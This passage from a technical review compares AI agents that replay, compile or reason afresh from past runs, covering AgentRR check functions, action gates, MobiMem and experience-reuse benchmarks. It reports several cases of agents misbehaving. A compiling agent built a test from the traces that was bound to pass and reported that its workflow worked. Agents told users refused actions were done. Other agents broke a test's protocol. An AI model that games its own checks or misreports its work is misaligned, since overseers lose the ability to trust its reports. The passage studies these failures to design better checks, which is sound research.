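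Ordinary software, called the engine, moves from one node to the next. It may use the answer from a DECIDE node to pick the next node, because the workflow lists the permitted answers and the engine rejects any others. It may never use the output of a GENERATE node this way. Suppose a model replied, "Probably the 7:00 one, unless tomorrow is a holiday." No declared branch would match that sentence, so something would have to interpret it, and that interpretation would determine the next node. If the developer instead limited the reply to a few branch names, the node should be a DECIDE node. Because free text never determines the next node, every possible path is visible in the graph.

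The ban restricts which path a run can take, but it doesn't ensure that the values used in the run are correct. A model can choose the gym alarm when the user meant the work alarm, and the engine will accept the answer because both are on the list. Free text can also do harm without choosing a branch. Some versions of the song workflow used a GENERATE node to read the cutoff year from the request. If the year had been wrong, the run would have followed the same nodes but deleted the wrong songs, although none of the test runs failed in this way.

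### What the typed workflows achieved

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested three families of tasks in AppWorld. In one, the agent must follow every artist in a genre who has a minimum number of followers. The others are the alarm and song tasks. They held back ten cases of each from the compiling agent. The costs below are means and the times are medians.

| Task | Solved: workflow / agent | Cost per run: workflow / agent | Time: workflow / agent | Model calls: workflow / agent |
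|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 10 / 10 | $0.000023 / $0.002247 | 0.5 s / 46 s | 1.0 / 9.3 |
| Alarms | 10 / 9 | $0.000034 / $0.001573 | 0.6 s / 38 s | 2.0 / 7.7 |
| Songs | 10 / 10 | $0 / $0.004111 | 0.6 s / 62 s | 0 / 13.3 |

The workflows solved all 30 cases and the agent solved 29. This doesn't show that the workflows are more reliable, because in its one failure the agent changed the alarms correctly but returned "22:30" where the grader expected no answer. García-Carrasco and colleagues claim only comparable success at far lower cost, with a median run 98 times cheaper and 76 times faster.

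Two further tests suggest that the workflows were cheap because the model read so little text: 452 input tokens per run, against about 90,000 for the agent. In the first test, a large general-purpose model answered the DECIDE questions instead of a small specialised one. The workflows still solved all 30 cases, at about seven times their original cost but a twentieth of the agent's. In the second, a model received all the traces for a task in one prompt and wrote new code for each case. It also solved all 30, so the typed nodes weren't necessary for success on these tasks, but it cost three times as much as the agent because it had to read the traces again every time.

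The experiment also provides little evidence about the rule on choosing branches, because no model answer in the artist and alarm workflows selected a branch directly. Each DECIDE answer went to an EXECUTE node as data, and code chose the branch.

### When compiling pays for itself

Compiling costs money before it saves any. Let C be the cost of collecting the traces and compiling them, a the cost of one run by the agent and r the cost of one run of the workflow. After N runs, the agent has cost Na and the workflow has cost C + Nr, so the workflow becomes cheaper once

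N > C / (a − r)

For the artist task, C was $0.110 and the saving per run was $0.002224, so it takes 50 runs to recover the cost. The alarm task needed 41, and the song task the 31 mentioned earlier. Making the workflow cheaper to run would hardly change these numbers, because r is already tiny compared with a. The time to break even depends mainly on the cost of building the workflow and how often the task comes up. A weekly task would take between seven months and a year, and if the app changed in the meantime, the user might have to pay for another compilation. The same calculation isn't possible for FlashScript, *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) or PreAct, which compiles runs on graphical interfaces, because their papers don't give the cost of compilation.

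The break-even point is lower if the traces come from work the agent had to do anyway, because compilation is then the only added cost. Compilation cost four to seven cents, and the savings would cover that after about 32, 27 and 13 runs for the three tasks. Users who care more about time than money would benefit sooner, since compilation took three to five minutes and the time saved would make up for that within four to seven runs.

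Fallback raises the number of runs needed to break even. If the workflow hands back a fraction f of requests after trying them, the average saving per request drops to (1 − f)a − r. With one request in ten handed back, the artist task would need about 55 runs instead of 50. The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes, which could easily outweigh the other terms. Each run saves only about a fifth of a cent, so wrongly deleting one music library would cancel the savings from a great many successful runs.

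### What the compiling agent learns from the traces

The artist workflow solved all ten test cases when the compiling agent had seen only one trace, whereas the alarm and song workflows needed three. Three traces are unlikely to be enough in general. A workflow will probably fail on requests that vary in a way none of its traces shows, and adding more traces of the same kind won't help.

The test could not reveal such failures because the three families contained only 20 different requests, and the traces covered all of them, including the specific genre or year. The results therefore show that the workflows can handle unfamiliar accounts, but not what would happen if a user rephrased a request or asked for something slightly new.

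As with songs, compiling each of the other two families repeatedly produced different programs with consistent results. All nine workflows, three per family, solved all ten of their cases, but the three for artists had 20, 15 and 19 nodes. Someone who has reviewed one version would therefore have to review the next from scratch.

The compiling agent can also misjudge its own work. It is supposed to run each new workflow in a copy of the apps and compare the changes with those in the traces. In one early attempt, the workflow made every change correctly but never notified the app that the task was complete, which the grader required. In another, the compiling agent rebuilt the list of artists it had seen in the traces, ran the workflow against that list and reported that it worked. The test was bound to pass because its data and the workflow's answers both came from the traces. García-Carrasco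 and colleagues then added a rule that any value an operation returns must come from the live system. Running the workflow on a new user's account would also have exposed the problem, because the list would not have matched the artists there.

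## Letting a recorded experience guide the model, within checks

A compiled workflow handles only the variations someone foresaw. If Priya writes that she can meet "on Thursday, or else once the board has met", a program that expects a single day has no branch for her answer, though a model could probably handle it. AgentRR, which Feng and colleagues proposed in May 2025, uses a model for such cases, guided by past runs and limited by separate checks. They call this principle bounded intelligence.

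### From traces to experiences

AgentRR works in three phases. In the record phase, it saves a trace while a person or an agent completes the task. In the summary phase, a model or a person compares traces of similar tasks, keeps what they have in common and leaves the differences for the model to settle during replay. This produces an experience and tests called check functions. In the replay phase, a model uses the experience to carry out a new task, and the check functions test its actions.

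Feng and colleagues describe all this with a state-transition diagram. Each node is a state, such as "inbox open" or "logged in", and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. A completed run is a path through the diagram:

S₀ –A₁→ S₁ –A₂→ S₂ … –Aₙ→ Sₙ

An agent that reasons from scratch has to find a path that completes the task among all the actions each state allows. If ten screens in a row offer 20 actions each, there are about ten trillion possible sequences. An experience is a small set of paths that have worked. If it leaves two choices on each screen, 1,024 sequences remain, and a weaker model has a better chance of picking a good one.

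Experiences can be low-level or high-level. A low-level experience for the meeting with Priya might be a script that clicks particular buttons in one calendar app, with parameters for the name and the time. It runs quickly but depends on the app's layout. A high-level experience might be only a plan to find the request, look for a free hour on the proposed day, book it and reply. That plan would work in any calendar app, but a model has to turn it into actions.

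AgentRR aims to use the lowest level that still has the highest success rate. If the app and platform are the same as in the recording, that is usually the script. If they have changed, or the script can't do what the user wants, the system falls back to the high-level plan. Feng and colleagues note that this fallback needs a more capable model. The model has the most freedom in these less familiar situations, so the check functions matter most there.

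### What a check function tests

A check function can test four kinds of thing. The examples in the middle column come from Feng and colleagues, and those on the right apply the same idea to Priya's meeting.

| What it tests | Example of a violation | In the calendar task |
|---|---|---|
| Execution flow: the run stays within defined states | an agent pays for an order before the user confirms it | the agent sends an invitation without having looked at the calendar |
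| State preconditions: the current state permits the action | an agent fills in a form field while one that it depends on is still empty | the agent books an hour that is no longer free |
| Parameters: the values match the user's task | an agent enters a value that differs from the user's | the agent invites a different Priya |
| Safety invariants: certain conditions hold throughout | a loop runs too many or too few times | the agent sends the same invitation twice |

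These functions make up the system's trusted computing base, the part that has to work correctly for the whole to be safe. Engineers try to keep it small because people can inspect a small program thoroughly. A user can read ten lines of code that block unconfirmed payments, but nobody can tell from a model's billions of parameters whether it will ever make such a payment. Feng and colleagues therefore want each check function to be much smaller than the agent's model, and suggest manual audits and bug bounties to find mistakes in these functions.

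A check function may also be a rule in ordinary language that a second model applies. An auditor can read the rule but can't be sure how the model will interpret it, so this version loses part of the benefit of a small trusted base. A check's reliability also depends on how it gets its information. A function that reads the screen with text recognition can misread it, while one that blocks payment requests at the network level doesn't depend on what the screen shows.

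Feng and colleagues write that once a user has audited and trusted the check functions, the agent is guaranteed to meet the user's safety requirements. This guarantee covers only requirements that someone wrote into a function, so even a perfect check on payments would not stop the agent from emailing the wrong person. The function must also have access to the information it needs to check each requirement.

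### The date and the gate

In AgentRR's worked example, a user records two traces of filling in an online form, one from top to bottom and one in a different order. AgentRR first replays both to check that they still work, since web pages often regenerate their elements and the element a recorded click targets may no longer exist. A model then summarises the traces into a script with parameters and a plan in words.

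During replay, the model tries to enter the date after filling in the "gate" field. The web page would accept this, but the check function refuses the call because neither trace filled in the date after the gate. The refusal makes sense if the choice of gate depends on the date, because a new date could make the earlier choice invalid. If the two fields are independent, the check function has blocked a correct action. The traces alone don't show whether the fields are independent.

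In half of all possible orders the date comes after the gate, so a rule inferred from two examples can exclude a lot. More recordings help slowly. Suppose one person in five would fill in the gate first. The chance that none of k independent traces shows that order is

P(order never recorded) = 0.8ᵏ

which is 64% for two traces and still 11% for ten. Feng and colleagues accept this cost. They say that generalising too far would weaken the safety that comes from following human traces, so their prototype generalises cautiously and concentrates on repetitive tasks such as forms, hotel bookings and online purchases.

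The AgentRR paper presents the form only as a case study. It reports that OpenAI's computer-using agent spent about three minutes on the form without completing it, but gives no time or success rate for AgentRR. Its overall comparison is a table that rates an ordinary agent low on accuracy and high on generality, a traditional replay tool the reverse, and AgentRR high on both. The paper doesn't measure how often AgentRR makes errors or how often its check functions let an unsafe action through.

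### Who records for whom

The recorder and the replayer can be different people or models. In programming by demonstration, a person records for a model. Feng and colleagues describe two other uses. A large, expensive model can work out a task for a small one that runs cheaply on a phone, which also keeps the user's data on the device. An untrusted model, perhaps on someone else's server, can also explore a task in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment). A small trusted agent then repeats only the approved actions in the real environment.

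Some evidence now supports having a strong model record for a weak one. *DeltaReplay* (Bai, Chen et al., 2026) gave a phone agent 42 successful recordings made by Qwen3.8-Flash and tested it on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 kinds of task in 20 Android apps. The agent's success rate rose from 43.1% to 53.4% when it ran on the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 49.1% without recordings, so the smaller model with recordings did slightly better than the model that made them, but the gap is only five tasks and each task ran once.

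Recordings from an untrusted model are harder to handle, because a recording that completes the task can still contain a harmful step, and a check function generated from that recording might treat the step as normal. Protection therefore depends on checks from a source other than the untrusted model. The same applies to the public store of experiences that Feng and colleagues envisage, where strangers could upload recordings.

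### Reusing actions on a phone

MobiMem, from the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns parts of AgentRR into a phone agent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Training* that a flagship smartphone already uses MobiMem's experience and replay features. MobiMem separates two functions that AgentRR combines. Experience templates describe to the model how to do a task, and a store of past actions lets the software skip the model on familiar steps.

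The store has two structures, ActTree and ActChain. ActTree keeps a tree for each app, with screens as nodes and actions as branches. Similar tasks usually begin the same way, so a small model estimates how many opening steps of an old task suit the new one, and the software replays those. The main model takes over when the tasks diverge. ActChain works with tasks that share a template, which marks each step as fixed or variable. It can skip the model on fixed steps anywhere in the task, and on variable steps if the value has appeared before.

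Suppose the phone has recorded the actions for sending a message to Priya, and the user now wants to send a different message to Omar, a new contact.

| Recorded step | Type | With ActTree | With ActChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the chat app | fixed | replay | replay |
| tap the search box | fixed | replay | replay |
| type "Priya" | variable | model | model |
| tap her name | variable | model | model |
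| type "Running ten minutes late" | variable | model | model |
| tap "Send" | fixed | model | replay |

Before replaying an action, MobiMem checks whether the interface has an element with the same identifier, type and text as in the recording, allowing for small differences. If it finds none, it discards the recorded action, lets the model handle the step and stores the model's action for next time.

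This test is much narrower than AgentRR's check functions. It confirms that there is a "Send" button to tap, but not that the message and recipient are right. If the model had picked the wrong Omar two steps earlier, the test would still pass. In the example, sending is also the only step the user can't easily undo, and ActChain replays it without a model because the button is the same for every message.

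Liu and colleagues measured reuse on 454 tasks of eight kinds, including email, train tickets, shopping and navigation. ActTree supplied 37.5% of the actions on average. ActChain supplied 59.7% with templates that a model wrote and 77.3% with templates that people wrote, because people grouped the fixed steps more carefully. Reuse was over 92% for booking hotels and trains and about 70% for shopping and web browsing.

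With the human templates, the average time per task on a server fell from 14.1 to 8.6 seconds for the agent model MobiMind-4B, from 14.7 to 8.8 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 38.0 to 16.2 for GUI-Owl-7B. The savings are smaller than the reuse rates because the phone still has to tap, scroll and load each screen. The savings are larger when the model is slow. On a phone's own processor, MobiMind-4B averaged 153.2 seconds per task without reuse, and most tasks took between 10 and 50 seconds with it.

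The templates also raised success rates on AndroidWorld, where Liu and colleagues used them to guide the model. The relative gain was 50.3% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 21% to 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-30B, and 10.5% for GUI-Owl-7B. (A relative gain of 50% takes a model from, say, 20 tasks in 100 to 30.) The best level of detail depended on the model. General-purpose models benefited more from low-level templates, since it is hard to work out how a particular app's buttons behave by reasoning alone. GUI-Owl's training in operating screens already covered this, so it gained more from high-level plans. These gains show that past experience is useful guidance for fairly small models, but not that replayed actions are more accurate than fresh ones.

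### How often a reused action is wrong

Liu and colleagues don't report how often MobiMem reused an action it shouldn't have. The closest figure is for an earlier phone version of AgentRR. In *MobiAgent*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report that replayed actions were correct more than 99% of the time in their test cases, but they don't give the number of cases. At 99% accuracy, a task with 15 replayed actions would have a 14% chance of including at least one wrong action, if the errors were independent.

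They argue that such errors do no lasting harm because a wrong action leads to an unexpected screen, the interface check fails, and the model takes over and usually goes back. Going back can undo opening the wrong menu, but it can't unsend a message or reverse a payment. *CORTEX* (2026) proves conditions under which a system can safely reuse a verified decision, but the proof explicitly excludes actions with side effects. Before such an action, the agent must recheck that the preconditions hold and that it has permission.

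The Shanghai group's newest system, described in *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (Bai, Zhang and Feng, 2026), adds more checks. It stores each action with evidence of what the screen showed before and after it. If a user who once ordered one jasmine milk tea now wants two, the system reuses the steps that open the shop, rewrites the quantity, and confirms that the screen shows two. If it can't find the quantity control, it rejects the recorded step and the model takes over. Dialogs about logins, permissions and payments also stop the replay.

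On real phones, the full system succeeded in 92% to 98% of cases when the phone's state, a value in the request or the request's wording had changed since the recording. Replay without these checks succeeded 35 to 50 percentage points less often.

In Bai, Zhang and Feng's AndroidWorld tests, reuse supplied 82.0% to 87.5% of actions and made the five agents 1.2 to 1.9 times faster, but success fell slightly for all of them, for example from 59.1% to 57.7% with GUI-Owl-7B. To calculate success with reuse, they took the tasks an agent had already solved, measured how often replay solved a similar one (97.7% for GUI-Owl), and multiplied that rate by the agent's original success rate, so the result could never exceed the original score. A fair comparison would also have the agent attempt those tasks a second time by fresh reasoning, since it would probably fail some of them too.

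The *DeltaReplay* experiments make that comparison. Like the Shanghai system, DeltaReplay decides at each step whether to replay the recorded action, change its values or leave the step to the model. It was tested on 22 AndroidWorld tasks, each matched with a recording of the same kind of task with different details. An agent using Qwen3.8-Flash solved 14 of them by reasoning afresh and 19 with DeltaReplay. Replaying the recordings exactly solved only two. When the system could adapt recorded steps but not hand any back to the model, it solved ten, fewer than the model did alone. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the system returning steps to the model at the right times.

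A separate model, Claude Fable 5.1, judged 150 steps without being told their source. It rated 83.7% of the replayed actions correct, 78.0% of the adapted ones and 75.5% of the fresh ones. With about 50 steps in each group, the differences could easily be chance, and the fresh group included the harder steps that no recording covered. The 16% error rate for replayed actions is far above the 1% that MobiAgent's figure implies, but most of these errors were taps that had no effect and only wasted a step. The judge found two harmful actions among the replayed steps, three among the adapted ones and six among the fresh ones. These numbers are too small to show whether replay is safer, but few other direct measurements exist.

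### Advice compared with enforcement

A system can also put the recordings in the prompt and let the model decide what to use. *DeltaReplay* tests this too. On the 22 tasks with a closely matching recording, this raised the number solved from 14 to 17. On 48 tasks where the only recordings were of other tasks in the same app, the success rate fell from 39.6% to 25.0%, apparently because the model followed examples that didn't apply.

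A high-level experience is advice of this kind, while a check function is a rule that the model can't override. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compare the two approaches directly in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, though their rules come from a user's instructions instead of past runs. In their simulated office projects, the user gives the agent a plan for buying equipment, with some steps that must come before others. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions one that is already finished. The agent should carry out each step once, when its prerequisites are complete, and repeat a step only if the user clearly orders it. The project counts as failed if the agent makes a single mistake.

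The table compares four ways of giving the agent information about finished, blocked and cancelled steps: the conversation alone, the conversation plus an accurate checklist, an instruction each turn such as "already done", and that instruction plus a software gate that refuses any action that breaks the rules. Each figure is the share of 128 ten-step projects without a mistake, for two open models from Alibaba. In the last column, the model reasons in writing before each reply.

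| | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist was always right, but the models often didn't act on it. Zhang, Kweon and Han looked at 52 cases in which Qwen3-235B, with only the conversation to go on, repeated a finished step. In 42 of them, the model's reply never mentioned that the step was done. The model treated the request as new, checked the prerequisites and went ahead. When they replayed these moments, adding the checklist cut the rate of repeats from 21% to 10%, and an explicit instruction not to redo the step cut it to 1%. The agent also got more projects right with a record it kept itself, mistakes included, than with the accurate checklist (70% versus 55%).

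The gate's high score is weak evidence of how good the model behind it is. A trivial program that has no memory and attempts every action the user mentions scored 99% behind the same gate. Feng and colleagues hope that check functions will make safety independent of the model's behaviour in this way. However, a gate can only block actions, so it can't make an agent take a step it has left out.

Stronger models need the gate less. In the last column, none of the differences between neighbouring rows is statistically significant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed all 32 projects from the conversation alone when it reasoned before replying and its instructions said that each step happens once. Without that instruction, it completed 16.

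### When the gate is wrong

Enforcement works only if the gate's record is correct. Zhang, Kweon and Han deliberately corrupted that record by marking unfinished steps as done or deleting prerequisites. With an average of 0.8 such errors per project, success fell from 98% to 72%, and with 1.9 it fell to 41%. AgentRR's rule about the date and gate fields would be this kind of error if the two fields were independent.

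The gate also has to identify which step the user means. When the researchers reworded the requests, its accuracy at this fell from 100% to 97.6%. These errors cut the success rate from 100% to 78% with the gate, and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone. In one case, the gate matched "the major equipment acquisition" to a different equipment purchase, which was already complete, and reported that there was nothing to do, which the agent accepted. Agents that had only the conversation or the checklist did no worse with the new wording, because the model interpreted it correctly.

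A correct record can still let through actions that nobody asked for. In a version of the test with real software tools, the user sometimes asked for a step whose prerequisites weren't finished. Qwen3.6-35B completed the prerequisites itself, then carried out the step, and the gate allowed every call because each was permissible by the time the agent made it. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user hadn't asked for raised success from 88% to 96%. In AgentRR's terms, a precondition check doesn't replace a check that compares the action with the user's request.

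Two outside benchmarks suggest when to use each approach. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where an agent handles customers' bookings under a written policy, a gate built from the policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. Showing the model the same information raised it to 52%, so advice alone produced most of the gain. Unlike advice, the gate also blocked every change that broke its rules. The agent still made at least one wrong change to a booking in 35% of conversations, down from 54%, because a change can follow the policy and still be a mistake.

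PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to do something when a cue comes up, and recognising the cue takes judgment. Qwen3-235B scored 77% when it could see the record and 70% to 72% with a gate. For Qwen3.6-35B, a gate that enforced its own judgment of the cues refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were correct, and the score fell to 55%, below the 63% the model scored with no help. Check functions are therefore better suited to questions with a definite answer in the record, such as whether the user has confirmed a payment, than to questions of judgment, such as whether a message sounds urgent.

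The gate also needs to notify the agent when it refuses an action. In the office projects, this notice came only on the following turn, and in 70 of 86 refusals with Qwen3.6-35B the agent's reply to the user read as if the work had been done. In a repeat test that gave the notice in the same turn, none of the replies after 89 refusals read this way, and success did not fall.

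## The case for reasoning afresh each time

Parameters, branches and check functions work only if someone foresaw what might vary. An agent that reasons afresh depends less on that foresight because it can react to what it finds. This matters when two tasks look alike but differ in a detail no recording captured. The agent may also find a better route than the recorded one, or notice that the usual procedure is wrong for the current task.

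### When last week's steps do harm

Suppose Priya now holds the budget review every Thursday. Each Monday she emails a document for the meeting, and the agent books a free hour, invites the budget team's mailing list and attaches the document. Replaying a recording of these steps has worked for two months. This Monday her email has the usual subject line, but the document is a draft list of job cuts and the message reads "Usual time. Only you, me and Dan for now."

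| Step | Replay | Fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| find Priya's latest email | finds it and takes the attachment | finds it and reads the message |
| book an hour on Thursday | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| choose whom to invite | the budget team's mailing list | Priya and Dan |
| attach the document | the whole team receives the list of job cuts | only Priya and Dan receive it |

Every replayed call succeeds. A check function that compares the recipients with those of earlier weeks would approve the invitation, and might block the correct one. A compiled workflow that asks a model only which day Priya wants would also send the list to everyone. Its developer could add a question about who may see the document, but the next unexpected problem will probably be different. Reviewing the recording in its first week wouldn't have caught the problem, because the steps were right that week.

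The fresh run avoids the harm because the model reads the message before it decides whom to invite. The model could still overlook the sentence about Dan, but pure replay cannot act on it.

### How well agents manage without a procedure

Agents have become much better at work that doesn't repeat. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model. Even the best agent still falls short on most projects, and the index can't show whether an agent should reason afresh about a job it did last week, because its projects are separate commissions.

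Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, ran a test closer to that question. They took command-line tasks with known solutions and, without telling the agents, changed something the solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. They kept only changes that broke the reference solution, so replaying it exactly would have solved none of the altered tasks.

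| | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

These figures are for the easiest of three sets of tasks. On the hardest, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 88.8% to 79.7%. GPT-5.5's scores are somewhat inflated, because Singh and colleagues used it to build the test and discarded any altered task the model never solved.

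Strong and weak agents differed more in how they responded to the change than in whether they noticed it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker agents more often retried what had already failed. When the instructions described the change in advance, agents regained on average 72% of the success they had lost.

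Starting fresh also doesn't stop an agent from sticking to a plan it made minutes earlier. *STT-Arena* (2026), which changes conditions partway through a task, describes agents that kept calling the same tools with similar arguments after the change, in one case for a route that had become blocked. Training can also create habits. In *Align While Search* (2025), an agent built on the older GPT-4o-mini and trained on expert runs had to find objects in unfamiliar homes. In 84.5% of its searches, it visited the rooms in an order it had learned in training.

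### Experience that misleads

An agent that draws on past runs can do worse than one that has never seen the task. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on small calendar, task-list and mail services. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting and correctly listed the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests" without announcing it. The agent's tool definition now listed "guests", but the agent wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the call and ignored the unknown field. The agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled, though the stored event had no participants. An agent without the earlier task read the definition and used "guests".

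In another set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 or 4 is the highest. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, mostly when they guessed correctly. Agents with valid experience succeeded every time, and agents whose experience predated a change succeeded in 23% of tasks. With complete documentation, agents with no experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, and those with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%.

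The experienced agents had largely stopped checking, with at most 6% searching the documentation before acting, whether their experience was valid or not. One model noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In tests with complete documentation, success after a change fell as experience grew, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) relates this persistence to the Einstellung effect in people, who often keep using a familiar solution when a better one is available.

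These results suggest a rough rule for when experience is worth using. Let v be the success rate with valid experience, o the rate with outdated experience and f the rate with none. If the service has changed since the earlier task with probability q, experience gives a higher average success rate when

q < (v − f) / (v − o)

With the incomplete documentation, the threshold is (100 − 63) / (100 − 23), or about 0.48, so experience is the better choice unless about half of all tasks follow a change. With good documentation, the threshold is much lower. It is about 0.08 if a fresh agent succeeds 95% of the time and one with outdated experience succeeds 40% of the time, both within the measured ranges. Fresh reasoning therefore works better where things change often and the agent can find out what it needs to know. The rule ignores the cost of the runs and treats all failures as equally bad.

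An agent may also trust a record that was wrong from the start. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a history of past choices with their scores and asked it to choose again. Swapping the scores between actions changed about 81% of its decisions, while moving intact records to other positions in the history changed none. The model sensibly based its decisions on which action had earned which score, but this also made it vulnerable to false scores.

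New measurements didn't always correct the error. In a second experiment, the model started from eight recorded trials of a machine-learning system, ran three new ones and submitted a final design. Its designs averaged 0.618 on the final test when the recorded scores were correct and 0.359 when they were swapped. With the same swapped scores, a simple program scored 0.443 by trying three random designs and submitting the best it had seen. The model recovered better when debugging code, where swapped scores changed its first choice of patch in 60% of runs but its final choice in only 17%.

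Mistakes in a history usually come from the agent itself. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* measures how much it matters which runs the system keeps. For each new case, three agents built on GPT-4o-mini received similar past cases as examples. The "checked" runs below are those that matched the known correct answer.

| Examples available | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
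| a fixed initial set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| the initial set plus every new run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| the initial set plus checked runs | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every run made two of the agents worse and barely affected the third, while adding only runs checked against the correct answer helped all three. But a live system rarely has that answer. When a language model judged the runs instead, the medical agent still improved, to 31.4%, but the driving agent fell to 37.0%, below its score with the fixed set.

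### Reasoning afresh from old evidence

A model can use the records of earlier runs as evidence and still choose each action afresh. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents gain from this, using 20 text games written with unfamiliar rules so that agents couldn't rely on knowledge from training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps a player get promoted and hard work doesn't. An agent plays each game five or ten times, and the methods being compared differ in what the agent carries from one attempt to the next. The scores below are averages over all attempts, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for an excellent game.

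| Carried over between attempts | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 | 30.5 |
| complete records of actions and results | 48.0 | 48.2 | 37.3 |
| written lessons from each attempt | 40.4 | 48.8 | 34.4 |
| a guiding prompt and a helper program, revised after each attempt | 48.0 | 51.3 | 31.8 |
| workflows drawn from successful attempts | 37.0 | 37.8 | 28.9 |

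Complete records helped all three models, so starting completely afresh hurts performance when the agent has something to learn. The workflows, the closest to the recordings in earlier sections, added little for two models and slightly lowered the third's score. The more processed forms of experience had mixed results. Li and colleagues suggest that a summary can turn a tentative conclusion into a fixed rule, whereas complete records let the agent reconsider it. In a game about combining gems, an agent tried one combination of a certain kind, and it failed. Its guiding prompt then ruled out a whole range of others, at least one of which would have worked.

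Following a known route can also keep an agent from finding a better one. In the same game, an agent that kept its full history decided that its list of recipes was complete and repeated a plan worth 426 points, although the best possible score was 791. Human players varied their actions more. After a worse attempt, the three best human players in each game set a new personal record on their next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

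Half of the games change their characters, menus or layouts between attempts but keep the same rules. This tests whether an agent has learned why an action worked. In one game, the player learns a king's tastes from the dishes he accepts. During several attempts in one series, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, though the king had rejected dishes in that position. Claude Opus 5 worked out which features the king liked and looked for them on each new menu.

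*More Memory, Worse Agents* tests an agent that keeps records of past runs but not the guidance it draws from them. For each task, the agent reads relevant records, writes itself guidance if that seems useful, and deletes the guidance afterwards. Across three models and three benchmarks of household, shopping and science tasks, this agent solved 59.9% of new tasks on average. Agents that kept only the records solved 53.5%, those that kept only the guidance solved 49.0%, and a standard agent with no memory solved about 41%. The agent that deleted its guidance also made the fewest model calls of the agents with memory, partly because it sometimes used the records without writing guidance.

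A small experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) suggests why reasoning at the moment of action matters. Agents moved files while background events locked and unlocked them. The agents learned which lock had changed but had to work out its new state from the history. Reasoning written just before an action did the most to prevent forbidden moves. Earlier notes helped agents that didn't reason at each step, but when a later event made a note wrong, those agents hardly responded to the event. Agents that reasoned again usually acted on the new event.

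### Inconsistency, cost and review

Defenders of replay can still object that fresh reasoning is unpredictable. In the FlashScript test, the unaided agent repeated its earlier tool calls in 72% of runs, while the compiled programs did so in every run. Variation between runs can do harm. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes agents that could delegate work to either of two assistants, one better than the other, over 50 rounds. Across 30 runs with the same setup, the agents tended to settle on one assistant within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs they chose the worse one. A user who saw only one of those runs would not have known that another would have gone better.

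But consistency is valuable only if the consistent result is good. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, restarted agents from 12 failed tasks and compared three responses: retrying, verifying the work and handing it to a new agent. For one version of GPT-5.6, two independent trials agreed on the best response 85.4% of the time, yet the chosen response succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The trials agreed because every response had failed, so all three tied for first place. (In more than half of the attempts across all the models, the agent broke the test's own protocol, which makes recovery look harder than it is.)

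Cost is a more lasting objection. An agent that reasons afresh incurs model costs on every run, including the many on which nothing has changed, whereas García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiled workflows paid for themselves within 31 to 50 runs. Extra care adds to the cost. In *Experience Rot*, telling the agent to read the documentation before acting raised model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and input tokens by 40% when its experience was still valid. Such increases matter more to a company that runs a task 10,000 times a day than to someone who runs it once a month.

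Fresh reasoning is also harder to review, because there is no recording to approve in advance and next week's procedure may be different. The reviewer can instead read the model's reasoning as it works. There is some evidence that written reasoning can guide what an agent does, at least on a small task. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave an agent reasoning written for a slightly different history, it acted on that reasoning even where its own history contradicted it. But somebody has to read the reasoning on every run, and soon enough to stop a bad step, which for the budget meeting means before the invitation goes out.

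### Whether stronger models need recordings

If models keep improving, detailed instructions may become a hindrance. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes guidance for Claude Fable 5 users that prompts and skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for it, with a recommendation to remove them if the model does better without them. This advice is based on experience and includes no measurements, but it matches the earlier finding that stronger models need gates less.

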